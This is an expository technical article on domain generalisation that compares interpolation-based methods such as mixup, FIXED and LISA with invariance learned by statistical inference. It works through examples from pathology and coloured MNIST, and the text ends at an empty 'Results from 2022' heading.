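# Invariance through interpolation in domain generalisation, compared with invariance by statistical inference

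## Domains, invariance and the meaning of interpolation

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a machine-learning model on data from several settings so that it performs well in a setting absent from the training data. The settings might be hospitals, cameras, countries or lighting conditions. Models tend to fail at this because training data contain local regularities, such as the colour of a laboratory's stain, that predict the right answer only where the data came from. Researchers have tried two broad remedies. One alters or blends the training data until the local regularities stop being useful. The other infers from data what stays constant, either by comparing the training settings with each other or by adjusting the model's internal features once it is used in the new setting.

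This failure has been measured in tumour detection. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks built from real changes of setting, includes a task in which a model must tell whether a small image patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The patches come from five hospitals. A conventionally trained classifier scored 93.2% on fresh patches from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70.3% on patches from a new one. Half the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%, and the classifier lost more than half of its advantage over guessing at the new hospital. Some of the gap may reflect harder slides there, since the two figures come from different tissue, and repeated training runs differed by several points. Earlier work on similar images suggests that hospitals differ mainly in staining.

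Pathology software now relies on much larger models, pretrained on up to millions of slides, but their features still reveal which hospital a slide came from. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten of these models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. A simple classifier on the features of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) grouped the same model's features for lymph-node slides from five Dutch centres. The groups partly matched the centres (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but not the presence of tumour (0.00). After fine-tuning on slides from other places, agreement with the centres fell to 0.01 and agreement with the presence of tumour rose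 to 0.67.

How much the signature reduces performance depends on the task. Akebli and Della Mea (2026), in *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, tested ten such models on unseen centres and scanners. The models had near-perfect scores when they only had to separate tumour from benign bowel tissue, but showed clear losses when they had to sort breast tissue into four classes. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports that, on soft-tissue tumours, even the best models lost 6–10% in accuracy on slides stained at other institutions. Adding a few of those slides to the classifier's training data recovered much of the loss, but a developer without slides from the new hospital cannot do that.

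### The setting in symbols

A domain $e$ is a probability distribution $P^e(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$: one hospital's patches and their diagnoses, say. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, split a predictor into two parts, $f = w \circ \phi$. The encoder $\phi$ turns an input into a list of numbers, its features or representation, and the classifier $w$ turns those numbers into a predicted label. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the predictor with the smallest average error on the pooled training data,

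$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one example. The formula contains no domain label. If a purple tint goes with tumour in the training hospitals, using the tint lowers the average, and ERM will use it. The tint is then a spurious feature: it predicts the label in the training domains but not in general.

In domain generalisation, the developer has labelled data from the training domains and no data from the test domain. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, keep this rule for both versions of the problem now in use, one with several training domains and a harder one with a single domain. Domain adaptation relaxes the rule by also giving the developer unlabelled data from the new domain, so a method can measure, for example, a new stain. Adaptation after deployment is called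 test-time adaptation. Because a generalisation method has no data from the test domain, it has to assume, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress, that some statistical regularity in the training domains will also hold in the next one.

### Three kinds of invariance

That assumed regularity is an invariance, a term that covers at least three different conditions. For example, an encoder might record only whether a patch has dark nuclei. In each of two hospitals, A and B, 90% of tumour patches and 10% of healthy patches have dark nuclei, but half of the patches at A contain tumour, compared with a tenth at B.

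| What should stay the same | In symbols | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The features | $P^e(\phi(X))$ | 50% of patches are dark | 18% of patches are dark |
| The features given the label | $P^e(\phi(X)\mid Y)$ | 90% of tumour patches, 10% of healthy ones | 90% of tumour patches, 10% of healthy ones |
| The label given the features | $P^e(Y\mid \phi(X))$ | 90% of dark patches are tumour | 50% of dark patches are tumour |

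Tumours look the same in both places and the microscopes give matching images, but only the middle row is constant. Tumours are rarer at B, which changes the share of dark patches and makes a dark patch there weaker evidence of tumour.

Suppose a developer insists on the top row and trains an encoder whose features have the same distribution at both hospitals. Any classifier that uses these features must flag the same share of patches at both. A classifier that makes no mistakes at A flags half the patches there, so it also flags half at B. Only a tenth of the patches at B contain tumour, so at least 40% of its answers there are wrong. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves a general lower bound: if the features match perfectly and the classifier makes no errors on the training domain, its error on the new domain is at least half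 the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the two sets of label rates.

Equal label rates do not make matching safe either. *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations* (Nguyen, Gal and colleagues, 2021) places one domain's inputs evenly on a circle of radius 2 and another's on a circle of radius 3. Dividing every point by its distance from the centre puts both domains on the unit circle, so the features match exactly. But the classes sit at different angles in the two domains, and in the extreme case a classifier trained on the first gets every answer wrong on the second. The encoder alone can cause the failure. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) constructs a one-dimensional problem that a single rule solves perfectly in both domains, and an encoder that aligns them so badly that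 reducing the error on the first increases the error on the second.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore require the properties in both the top and bottom rows, and they show that a representation with both exists exactly when the label rates are equal across domains. The rates must be equal because the tumour rate is the probability of tumour given each feature value, averaged over how often that value occurs. If neither of these changes between domains, the rate cannot change. When the rates are equal, an encoder that maps every image to the number 7 satisfies both conditions, so such a representation always exists, but this one is useless for prediction. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) makes the more general point that a useless representation can be invariant, which is why training always pairs invariance with a requirement for accurate prediction.

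*Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018) points out that matching the features alone assumes that only the inputs change across domains, while the relation of label to input stays the same. It proposes matching the features given the label instead. Matching the features alone can do harm even when the assumption holds. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a problem in which only the distribution of inputs changes and the raw input already supports one stable prediction rule. The matching procedure it analyses almost surely discards every non-zero representation that would support such a rule.

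The condition in the middle row also has a counterexample. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) gives a small example in which a representation has the same distribution given the label in both training domains, but the classifier built on it scores 100% on those domains and 62.5% on a new one. A better representation, the difference of the two inputs, scores 100% on every domain but violates the condition. The condition rejects the truly predictive feature because its distribution within each class differs between domains.

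Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, offer a way to choose which invariance condition to impose. Their running example is a model that screened retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand and performed unevenly. Suspected causes included room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. Here the disease affects the photograph, and it damages blood vessels in the same way in every clinic, so the distribution of features given the label should stay the same across domains. When the useful inputs are causes of the label, as when some medical tests measure causes of a disease, the distribution of the label given the features should stay the same instead. Matching the overall distribution of features is appropriate when a hidden factor influences both the label and some irrelevant aspect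 of the input. In their example of product reviews, cheerful people write cheerful reviews and also rate reviews as helpful, more so for books than for electronics. Even in this case, matching removes the irrelevant aspect but does not guarantee that one predictor works in every domain.

Wang and Veitch say that the wrong choice can increase a model's dependence on spurious features. The quality of their advice depends on how well the developer knows what causes what, and they leave open how often real changes of domain fit any of the three patterns.

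Methods that alter the training data usually aim for invariance on individual images, which is more direct than the table's conditions on whole distributions. They take an image $x$ and a changed version $t(x)$, such as the same patch with a different tint, and train the encoder towards $\phi(x)=\phi(t(x))$. Interpolation is one way to produce the changed version.

### Three senses of interpolation

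Two photographs of one street, taken at noon and at midnight, separate three operations that all go by the name of interpolation.

The simplest averages the two images pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda\, x_{\text{noon}} + (1-\lambda)\, x_{\text{midnight}}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The mixing weight $\lambda$ sets how much each image contributes. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the result looks like a double exposure, with hard midday shadows across lit street lamps and a translucent car that was there only at noon. *Deep Network Interpolation for Continuous Imagery Effect Transition* (2018) shows this ghosting in photographs that differ only in focus, where averaging pixels leaves see-through details at the edges of blurred leaves. Mixup, a training method that averages the labels along with the inputs, uses such images despite the ghosting.

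Mixing two distributions of photographs changes how often each kind of photograph appears but does not alter the photographs themselves. Let $P_{\text{noon}}$ be the distribution of noon photographs and $P_{\text{midnight}}$ that of midnight ones. Drawing from the mixture $\lambda P_{\text{noon}} + (1-\lambda) P_{\text{midnight}}$ means tossing a weighted coin and taking a picture from one distribution or the other, so no picture shows dusk. As $\lambda$ falls, the average brightness moves from day to night, although no single picture becomes dimmer. The support of the mixture, the set of inputs it can produce, is the union of the two original supports for every $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. Wang and Veitch note that some methods for robust prediction assume that test data come from a mixture of the training distributions. This assumption fails when a camera operates at dusk.

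Producing dusk requires moving along the underlying factor, the time of day. Let $P_\theta$ be the distribution of photographs at time $\theta$, where $\theta$ runs from noon to midnight. As $\theta$ increases, the sky reddens, colours fade and the lamps come on. No blend of the endpoints contains the look of dusk. *CoMoGAN* (2021), which translates daytime driving scenes into scenes at other hours, has to correct for this, because dusk is reddish and dawn purplish with the sun at the same height. It uses a simple model of how daylight fades and real pictures of dusk and dawn. *Deep Network Interpolation* produced a gradual nightfall from only day and night photographs, by interpolating between two trained networks instead of averaging the pixels of two images. The sequence looks natural, but that is a weaker standard than matching what the camera would have recorded at seven in the evening.

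Intermediate domains of this last kind measurably help in gradual domain adaptation, where a model adapts to a distant domain in steps. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) starts from upright handwritten digits and ends at digits rotated by 60 degrees, with at most one intermediate domain. That domain contains digits rotated by an angle in between, whereas averaging the pixels of an upright and a rotated digit would superimpose the two. Accuracy on the digits rotated by 60 degrees is highest when the intermediate angle is near 30 degrees, slightly lower when it is close to either end, and lower still without an intermediate domain.

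In practice, the senses overlap. Real intermediate data are often scarce, and *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) describes work that creates substitutes by averaging the representations of examples from the two ends, thus using the first operation in place of the third. Whether the average of a noon feature vector and a midnight one corresponds to dusk depends on how the encoder has arranged its features. Other methods in the same survey move the data along an optimal-transport path, which shifts one distribution onto another with the least total movement. Such a path changes the inputs themselves, whereas a mixture changes only their proportions.

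### Where the phrase comes from

"Invariance through interpolation" has an even looser meaning. The phrase dates from the first version, in December 2021, of a robotics paper by Yoneda, Yang and colleagues (2021), *Invariance Through Latent Alignment*, whose method was then called Invariance through Inference. It covers every method that widens the training distribution in the hope that deployment will fall inside it. Random changes of colour and domain randomisation, which varies a simulator's lighting and textures during training, both count, although neither has to average anything. Interpolation here is the opposite of extrapolation, so the new domain should lie within the support of the training data. Yoneda and colleagues object that someone must know in advance roughly what will change.

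They contrast this with "statistical inference in the latent space", the space of internal features. Their method records the features that the encoder produces in training. After deployment in the new domain, it adjusts the encoder until its features have the same distribution as in training, which is the condition in the top row of the table.

Inference also has a second, older meaning in domain generalisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe algorithms that assume some type of invariance and estimate it from the training domains, before any contact with a new one. One example is invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that allow one classifier to be the best in every training domain. Yoneda and colleagues instead group it with augmentation, because they say it too requires a rough idea of the coming change. They classify methods by whether they anticipate the new domain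 or wait until it arrives. If methods are classified by mechanism, invariant risk minimisation counts as inference, since it compares distributions and creates no new inputs. Comparison of training domains is also used beyond labelled images. In *Invariant Policy Optimization*, Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) use it to train controllers, including one for a robot that opens doors with varying physical properties.

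### The vocabulary of control

At each step $t$ of a control problem, the world is in a state $s_t$, such as the true positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The controller receives an observation $o_t$, usually a camera image, and its policy $\pi$ maps that observation to an action $a_t$, or to probabilities over actions. The action moves the world to a new state and earns a reward $R(s_t,a_t)$. The return is the total reward in an episode. Training often maximises the expected discounted return, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$, where a factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. In the problem that Yoneda and colleagues study, two domains share their states, rewards and laws of motion and differ only in how a state looks to the camera, because of a new background, new colours or a shifted viewpoint. An invariant policy would choose the same action for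 the same state in both. Zero-shot performance is the return in the new domain without further training there. Unlike a classifier's mistakes, a policy's mistakes compound, because a wrong action leads to states, and so to images, that a good policy would seldom have met in training.

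## Mixing pairs of training examples

Two superimposed photographs make a poor picture, yet networks trained on such blends often make fewer errors on ordinary images. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced the method. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 from the distribution $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$.
2. Pair each example in the current batch with a random partner from the same batch and average the two inputs: $\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$.
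3. Average their labels with the same weight: $\tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$.
4. Update the network on $(\tilde{x},\tilde{y})$ as if it were a real example.

The constant $\alpha$ controls how thoroughly the examples are mixed. At $\alpha=1$, every $\lambda$ is equally likely. When $\alpha$ is small, most draws of $\lambda$ fall near 0 or 1, so most mixtures are almost identical to one of the two original examples. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the method becomes ERM.

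Suppose a tumour patch and a healthy patch are mixed with $\lambda=0.7$, and a pixel at the same spot has brightness 200 in the tumour patch and 100 in the healthy one. The mixed pixel is $0.7\times200+0.3\times100=170$, and the label is 70% tumour, 30% healthy. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, a network that assigns this image a 90% probability of tumour has a loss of $-0.7\ln 0.9-0.3\ln 0.1\approx0.76$. One that assigns 70% has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. Training therefore favours a predicted tumour probability that matches the tumour patch's share of the mixture.

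Mixup cut one standard network's error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 5.6% to 4.2%. On the much larger ImageNet, it cut another network's error from 23.6% to 22.1%. The best $\alpha$ on ImageNet was between 0.1 and 0.4, and much larger values caused underfitting. These tests used new images from the training distribution, so they do not measure domain generalisation.

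Mixup is meant to address a weakness of ERM, which checks a predictor only at the training points. A large network can memorise those points and behave erratically near them. Vicinal risk minimisation, an older principle, trains on a neighbourhood around each point instead. Ordinary augmentation does this with flips and small rotations, but someone must know which changes preserve the label. Mixup does not need this knowledge because it creates the neighbourhood by interpolating between training examples, and it interpolates their labels too.

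Two well-known variants change what gets mixed. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) picks a layer of the network at random, runs two batches up to that layer, averages their hidden features and labels, and continues from there. *CutMix* (2019) pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label in proportion to area, which avoids ghosting. CutMix raised the ImageNet accuracy of a common network by 2.28 points.

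### What mixing does to the learned function

Mixup favours functions that change linearly between training examples. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with mixup and one without, at points between pairs of training images. The mixup network less often predicted a class that matched neither image in the pair, and its output changed less steeply with the input.

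A Taylor expansion makes this effect explicit. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, work with losses of the form $h(f(x)) - y f(x)$, which include the logistic loss. Such a loss is linear in the label, so a mixture labelled 70% tumour costs the same as a tumour example with weight 0.7 plus a healthy one with weight 0.3. Each half is then an original example with its own label, displaced by $(1-\lambda)(r-x_i)$ towards another training input $r$. Expanding to second order in the displacement gives

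$$L_{\text{mixup}} \approx L_{\text{ERM}} + R_1 + R_2 + R_3,$$

$$R_1 = \frac{a}{n}\sum_i \big(h'(f(x_i))-y_i\big)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top(\bar{x}-x_i),$$

$$R_2 = \frac{b}{2n}\sum_i h''(f(x_i))\;\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\big(\nabla f(x_i)^\top (r-x_i)\big)^2\Big],$$

$$R_3 = \frac{b}{2n}\sum_i \big(h'(f(x_i))-y_i\big)\;\mathbb{E}_r\Big[(r-x_i)^\top\nabla^2 f(x_i)\,(r-x_i)\Big].$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average training input, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that depend on $\alpha$ (1/3 and 1/6 when $\alpha=1$). $R_2$ penalises slope, growing with the square of how fast the output changes towards other training examples. $R_3$ involves curvature, weighted by the prediction error. Since some of those examples come from other domains, $R_2$ discourages sensitivity to whatever separates the domains. It also discourages sensitivity to whatever separates the classes.

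$R_1$ can be negative and so reward slope, a problem that *MixupE* (2022) also notes. In *On Mixup Regularization*, Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020) derive a related expansion in which the main penalty pulls the function's slope towards a matrix $J$ rather than towards zero. For squared error, $J$ is close to the coefficients of a linear regression of the label on the input, so if tint predicts tumour in the training data, $J$ includes tint. They also prove that, for a linear predictor with squared error, mixup has exactly the same best solution as ERM.

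Their analysis also shows that mixup pulls every input and label towards the average. At $\alpha=1$ each moves a quarter of the way, so with two equally common classes a label of 1 becomes 0.875 before random variation is added. Reversing this shift at test time raised accuracy on ordinary CIFAR images but lowered it on artificially corrupted ones.

Both expansions assume small displacements, but a mixture with $\lambda=0.5$ lies halfway to another image. In small experiments, training on the approximate loss closely reproduced training on the real one. Carratino and colleagues had to drop the curvature term to keep training stable. *MixupE* shows that an accurate expansion may need many more terms.

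### From mixtures to invariance

Mixup ignores domain labels, so nothing so far makes it favour the class over the domain. A result from research on fairness supplies the connection. Chuang and Mroueh (2021), in *Fair Mixup*, wanted a classifier's average output to be equal for two groups, such as men and women. The same mathematics applies to two domains $P_0$ and $P_1$. Draw $x_0$ from the first and $x_1$ from the second, let $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t x_1$, and write $\mu(t)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)]$ for the average output a fraction $t$ of the way across. Then

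$$\mu(1)-\mu(0)=\int_0^1 \mu'(t)\,dt=\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x_t)^\top(x_1-x_0)\big]\,dt.$$

The difference in average output between the domains is the sum of the small changes along the path of mixtures joining them. If the derivative is zero everywhere, the difference is zero, but the difference can also be zero when the output changes along the path, as when the average rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and falls back to 0.5. Chuang and Mroueh therefore penalise $\int_0^1|\mu'(t)|\,dt$, where $\mu(t)$ is the average output at point $t$ on the path. This penalty is 0.8 in the example and is never smaller than the difference between the domains. On census records, face photographs and online comments, it gave a better trade-off between precision and equal treatment on held-out data than penalising the difference directly. The held-out data came from the same groups as the training data, so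 the experiments did not test a new domain.

Plain mixup has no such penalty, but its mixed labels set a target for the same derivative. Along the path from $x_0$ to $x_1$, the target is $(1-t)y_0+t y_1$, whose slope is $y_1-y_0$. If the two examples share a label, the slope is zero. A predictor that fits all such mixtures has a constant output along each path, so $\mu'(t)=0$. The average prediction given the label is then the same in both domains. This is weaker than invariance of the features given the label, because it constrains only the average output. If the labels differ, the output has to change along the path, and any feature that differs between the two examples can produce the change, so domain information can remain in the predictor.

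A network that labels every training image correctly already gives the same output for any two training images with the same label, even if it relies on tint. Mixing the two images also constrains the output at points between them. This did little for ordinary accuracy when Zhang, Cisse and colleagues mixed only within classes, as the best CIFAR-10 error was 5.2%, the same as for ERM. Mixing same-label pairs may therefore look useless in a test without a change of domain, even when it can remove domain information.

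### A linear predictor with one colour coordinate

Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of tissue patches, each labelled $1$ for tumour or $-1$ for healthy tissue. One hospital's patches are stained purple ($c=1$), and 90% of them contain tumour. The other's are stained pink ($c=-1$), and 10% contain tumour. The nuclei in a patch are either dark ($s=1$) or pale ($s=-1$). At both hospitals, they are dark in 80% of tumour patches and pale in 80% of healthy ones. The predictor is $f=w_s s+w_c c$, and the sign of $f$ gives the predicted label.

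Fitting by least squares gives $w_s\approx0.28$ and $w_c\approx0.67$. The colour weight is larger, so the stain always determines the prediction. The predictor is right on 90% of the training patches. At a new hospital where every patch is stained purple and half contain tumour, the predictor labels every patch as tumour and is right 50% of the time.

By the theorem of Carratino and colleagues, Mixup over random pairs leaves both weights unchanged. The model keeps its weight on colour because 81% of the pairs that join the two hospitals combine a purple tumour patch with a pink healthy one. From the pink end to the purple end of such a path, $c$ and the label both rise by 2, so the weights $w_c=1$ and $w_s=0$ match the target perfectly along that path.

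In the 18% of cross-hospital pairs that share a label, the colour still changes by 2 from one patch to the other, but the nuclei are equally dark on average in both. The average output therefore changes by $2w_c$, while the target stays the same. Training only on these pairs, with $\lambda$ uniform, gives $w_c=0$ and $w_s\approx0.76$. The predictor now relies on the nuclei and is right on 80% of patches at all three hospitals, which is 10 points lower than before at the training hospitals and 30 points higher at the new one.

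The choice of pairs removes the colour here, not the averaging. The same pairs, left unmixed, also give $w_c=0$, because purple and pink are then equally common within each class. When the predictor is linear, the path adds nothing to Chuang and Mroueh's penalty, since the derivative is the same at every $t$. Their choice of which difference to penalise still matters. Equalising the average output across the hospitals without separating the labels penalises $|0.96\,w_s+2w_c|$, which includes the weight on the useful nuclei because tumour rates differ. Their alternative, which compares the hospitals separately within each label, penalises only the colour weight. For a deep network, whose slope can vary along the path, the intermediate points add constraints beyond those at the ends.

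### Mixing across domains

Early methods that deliberately mixed across domains were designed for domain adaptation, so they had unlabelled images from the target domain. *Adversarial Domain Adaptation with Domain Mixup* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) blends a labelled source image with an unlabelled target image. The blend gets a domain label instead of a class label, so with $\lambda=0.7$ it counts as 70% source. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict this proportion, while the encoder learns features that make the domain hard to recognise. The method also mixes the features of the two images, to fill in the space between the domains. In a transfer from Amazon product pictures to webcam pictures of office supplies, accuracy was 76.7% without mixing. Mixing pixels raised it to 78.1%, mixing features to 82.1%, and both together to 83.2%.

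Yan, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Improve Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Mixup Training*, mix class labels as well, which requires guessing the labels of the target images. They average the network's predictions over several altered copies of each target image, sharpen the result, and mix it with the source label. A further loss term pushes the features of a mixed image towards the mixture of the two images' features. In a transfer between two sets of small photographs (STL to CIFAR), a method that only aligned features scored 63.4%. Mixing within each domain raised this to 75.7%, mixing across domains to 79.2%, and the feature term to 81.6%. Mixing within each domain therefore gave about two-thirds of the total gain, although that share might differ if the parts were added in another order.

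Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FIXED*, identify two faults in using plain mixup for domain generalisation with several training domains. First, mixup increases the variety of all features without separating domain from class, so a mixture of two classes from different domains can land among real examples of one class while carrying a label halfway between the two. Second, mixup creates noisy points where a class in one domain lies close to a different class in another, because mixtures fall into the crowded region with conflicting labels.

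Other work supports the concern about noise. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which mixup fails to minimise the ordinary training error, though mild conditions on the data rule this out. According to *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024), *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) reports that test performance can improve and then worsen over a long training run, because the network fits clean patterns early and the noise in the mixed labels later.

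FIXED first trains the encoder against a domain discriminator, so that the features carry little information about the domain, and then mixes those features and their class labels. A large-margin loss pushes examples away from the boundaries between classes, so mixtures conflict with real data in fewer places. *Towards Optimization and Model Selection for Domain Generalization* (2022), by the same researchers, instead limits the noise from mixing by restricting which examples may mix.

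The image tests used PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) and Digits-DG (four sets of digits). Three other tasks involved recognising activities from wearable sensor data for new people, new body positions or new datasets. The table gives average accuracy on domains not used in training.

| Test | ERM | Plain mixup | Best rival method | FIXED |
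|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.7% | 85.7% |
| Office-Home | 63.0% | 62.1% | 63.7% | 64.8% |
| Digits-DG | 75.6% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Wearable sensors, average of three tasks | 44.5% | 47.7% | 48.5% | 55.0% |

Plain mixup scored less than a point below ERM on all three image sets and beat it on the sensor data. The full method's 6.5-point gain over the best rival, reported in the abstract, is the average on the sensor data; its gains on the image sets were about 1, 1 and 0.3 points. Both parts of the method mattered on PACS. Plain mixup with the margin loss scored 83.3%, as did domain-invariant features with the margin loss but no mixing, 2.4 points below the full method.

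### Recent theory of mixup under distribution shift

Theory from 2025 and 2026 covers parts of the problem. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) combines mixup with a worst-case loss,

$$\tilde{\ell}(f,(x,y))=\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\rho}\ell(f(x'),y),$$

which charges the predictor for the most damaging input within a distance $\rho$. This covers every change of a limited size, whereas a new stain may move every pixel a long way in one direction.

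*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) hypothesises that a student network trained on a teacher's predictions for mixed images becomes more linear than its teacher, and that this linearity extends beyond the mixtures and helps when the data change smoothly. However, linearity does not protect against the shift in the two-hospital example, because the predictor that relies on the stain is already perfectly linear.

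*MDGMIX* (2026), which mixes parts of graphs from several domains, bounds the error on a new domain by a sum of five terms. Better mixing can reduce the term that measures how far the mixed training data are from an ideal reference distribution, but mixing cannot change the term that measures the intrinsic structural difference between the training domains and the new one.

Information about the new domain could help with that second term. Heidari and Guo (2025), in *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization*, get this information from a written description, such as "night-time driving in snow". They shift the features of training images towards a language model's encoding of the description, then mix the original features of one image with the shifted features of another. Their method outperformed earlier methods that train on a single domain, but someone must know in advance where the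 model will be used.

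## Choosing which pairs to mix

In the two-hospital example, mixing took the stain out of the predictor only when each pair joined the two hospitals and shared a label. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, built a training method on choices of this kind. The method, LISA (learning invariant predictors with selective augmentation), keeps mixup's averaging and changes only the pairs. Each training step goes as follows:

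1. Draw a mixing weight $\lambda$ from a Beta distribution. The experiments use $\text{Beta}(2,2)$, which is symmetric and favours values near one half.
2. Draw a batch of examples, each with a label and a domain.
3. Toss a weighted coin that lands heads with probability $p_{\text{sel}}$.
4. On heads, give each example a random partner with the same label from a different domain. On tails, give it a partner from the same domain with a different label.
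5. Average the inputs and the labels with weight $\lambda$, and update the network on the result.

Same-label mixing leaves the label unchanged, while same-domain mixing produces a blended label, as in ordinary mixup. The developer tunes $p_{\text{sel}}$ by validation. Yao and colleagues set it to 0.5 on three image datasets with two domains each, where domain and label were correlated, and to 1 everywhere else, so all their results on unseen domains come from same-label mixing alone. For some image datasets they replaced averaging with CutMix, and for text they mixed hidden features.

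### The coloured digits

In Coloured MNIST, the task is to tell low handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). Each digit is red or green, and the colour serves as the domain. In training, 80% of the high digits are red and 80% of the low ones are green. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that identifies every digit correctly is right 75% of the time. A classifier that uses only colour is right on 80% of the training images, so ERM favours it.

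Let redness be 1 for a red image and 0 for a green one, so a blend with weight 0.7 on a red image and 0.3 on a green one has redness 0.7. Before mixing, the average redness is 0.8 for high digits and 0.2 for low digits.

Under same-label mixing, every pair contains one red and one green digit. The blend has redness $\lambda$ if the red digit came first and $1-\lambda$ if the green one did. Red comes first in 80% of the pairs of high digits and in 20% of the pairs of low digits. The order makes no difference if the Beta distribution is symmetric, because $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ then have the same distribution. Both classes therefore have the same distribution of redness, centred on 0.5, and colour no longer predicts the label. Without this symmetry, colour would still predict the label. For example, if $\lambda$ averaged 0.7, the average redness would be $0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3=0.62$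 for high digits and 0.38 for low ones.

Same-colour mixing pairs a high digit with a low digit of the same colour. The blended label, measured as the share of "high", is again $\lambda$ or $1-\lambda$. By the same symmetry, its distribution is identical for red and green images, with an average of 0.5. Before mixing, the average was 0.8 for red images and 0.2 for green ones. As the blend moves from one image in a pair to the other, the label changes while the colour stays fixed, so only the shapes can explain the change.

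Random pairs leave the correlation in place. If the two classes are equally common, 34% of random pairs match in both colour and label, 34% differ in both, and only 32% are pairs that LISA would use. Among the pairs that differ in both, 94% join a red high digit to a green low one, so redness and label rise together. Writing $r$ for redness, $y$ for the label (1 for high) and a tilde for mixed values,

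$$\operatorname{Cov}(\tilde r,\tilde y)=\big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]+\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]\big)\operatorname{Cov}(r,y)=0.6\times0.15=0.09.$$

Mixing reduces the variances of redness and label from 0.25 to 0.15, and their covariance from 0.15 to 0.09. The correlation therefore stays at $0.15/0.25 = 0.09/0.15 = 0.6$.

### The theorem on worst-group error

A group is a combination of label and domain, such as green high digits, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Yao and colleagues prove that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM or plain mixup in a simplified setting with two labels and two domains. The two labels are equally common, as are the two domains. Inputs in each of the four groups follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance matrix for all groups. Going from label 0 to label 1 moves the average input by the same vector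 $\Delta$ in both domains. Two minority groups each make up a fraction $\alpha<1/4$ of the data, and the linear classifier is fitted by least squares.

Let $\delta$ be the difference in average input between the domains for a fixed label. In the pooled data, the average inputs of the two classes then differ by

$$\tilde\Delta=\Delta+(1-4\alpha)\,\delta.$$

For the coloured digits $\alpha=0.1$, so the classes differ by the real difference in shape plus 60% of the difference in colour. The least-squares solution depends on the covariance between input and label. This covariance is proportional to $\tilde\Delta$, which includes the colour difference, under ERM and plain mixup, but to $\Delta$ alone under either kind of LISA mixing. The theorem therefore holds for any $p_{\text{sel}}$, up to a sampling error that is small when the minority groups contain many more examples than the input has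 dimensions.

The theorem also requires a strong spurious correlation, meaning that $\tilde\Delta$ and $\Delta$ point in sufficiently different directions. A further condition limits how far apart the classes may be. With $\text{Beta}(2,2)$ weights, the pooled class averages must lie within about 1.1 standard deviations of each other, so the proof covers only classes that overlap heavily. LISA may still outperform the alternatives outside this range, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

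The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that both domains share the same class difference $\Delta$. If they don't, a classifier trained with same-label mixing learns the average of the two differences. Suppose dark nuclei indicated tumour at one hospital and indicated healthy tissue equally strongly at the other. The average would be zero, and a linear classifier would learn nothing about nuclei. If the covariances differ, the best linear rule can also differ between domains, in which case no single linear rule is best for both.

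LISA's advantage also disappeared in experiments without a spurious correlation. When Yao and colleagues balanced the groups, plain mixup beat LISA by 74.3% to 73.2% on the coloured digits, by 88.2% to 87.1% on photographs of birds and by 88.9% to 87.2% on photographs of faces.

A second theorem covers an unseen domain, which must keep the same class difference and covariance. The new domain may shift every input by one fixed vector, as a new tint might, but the theorem limits the direction in which the domain may lie from the training data.

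### Results from 2022

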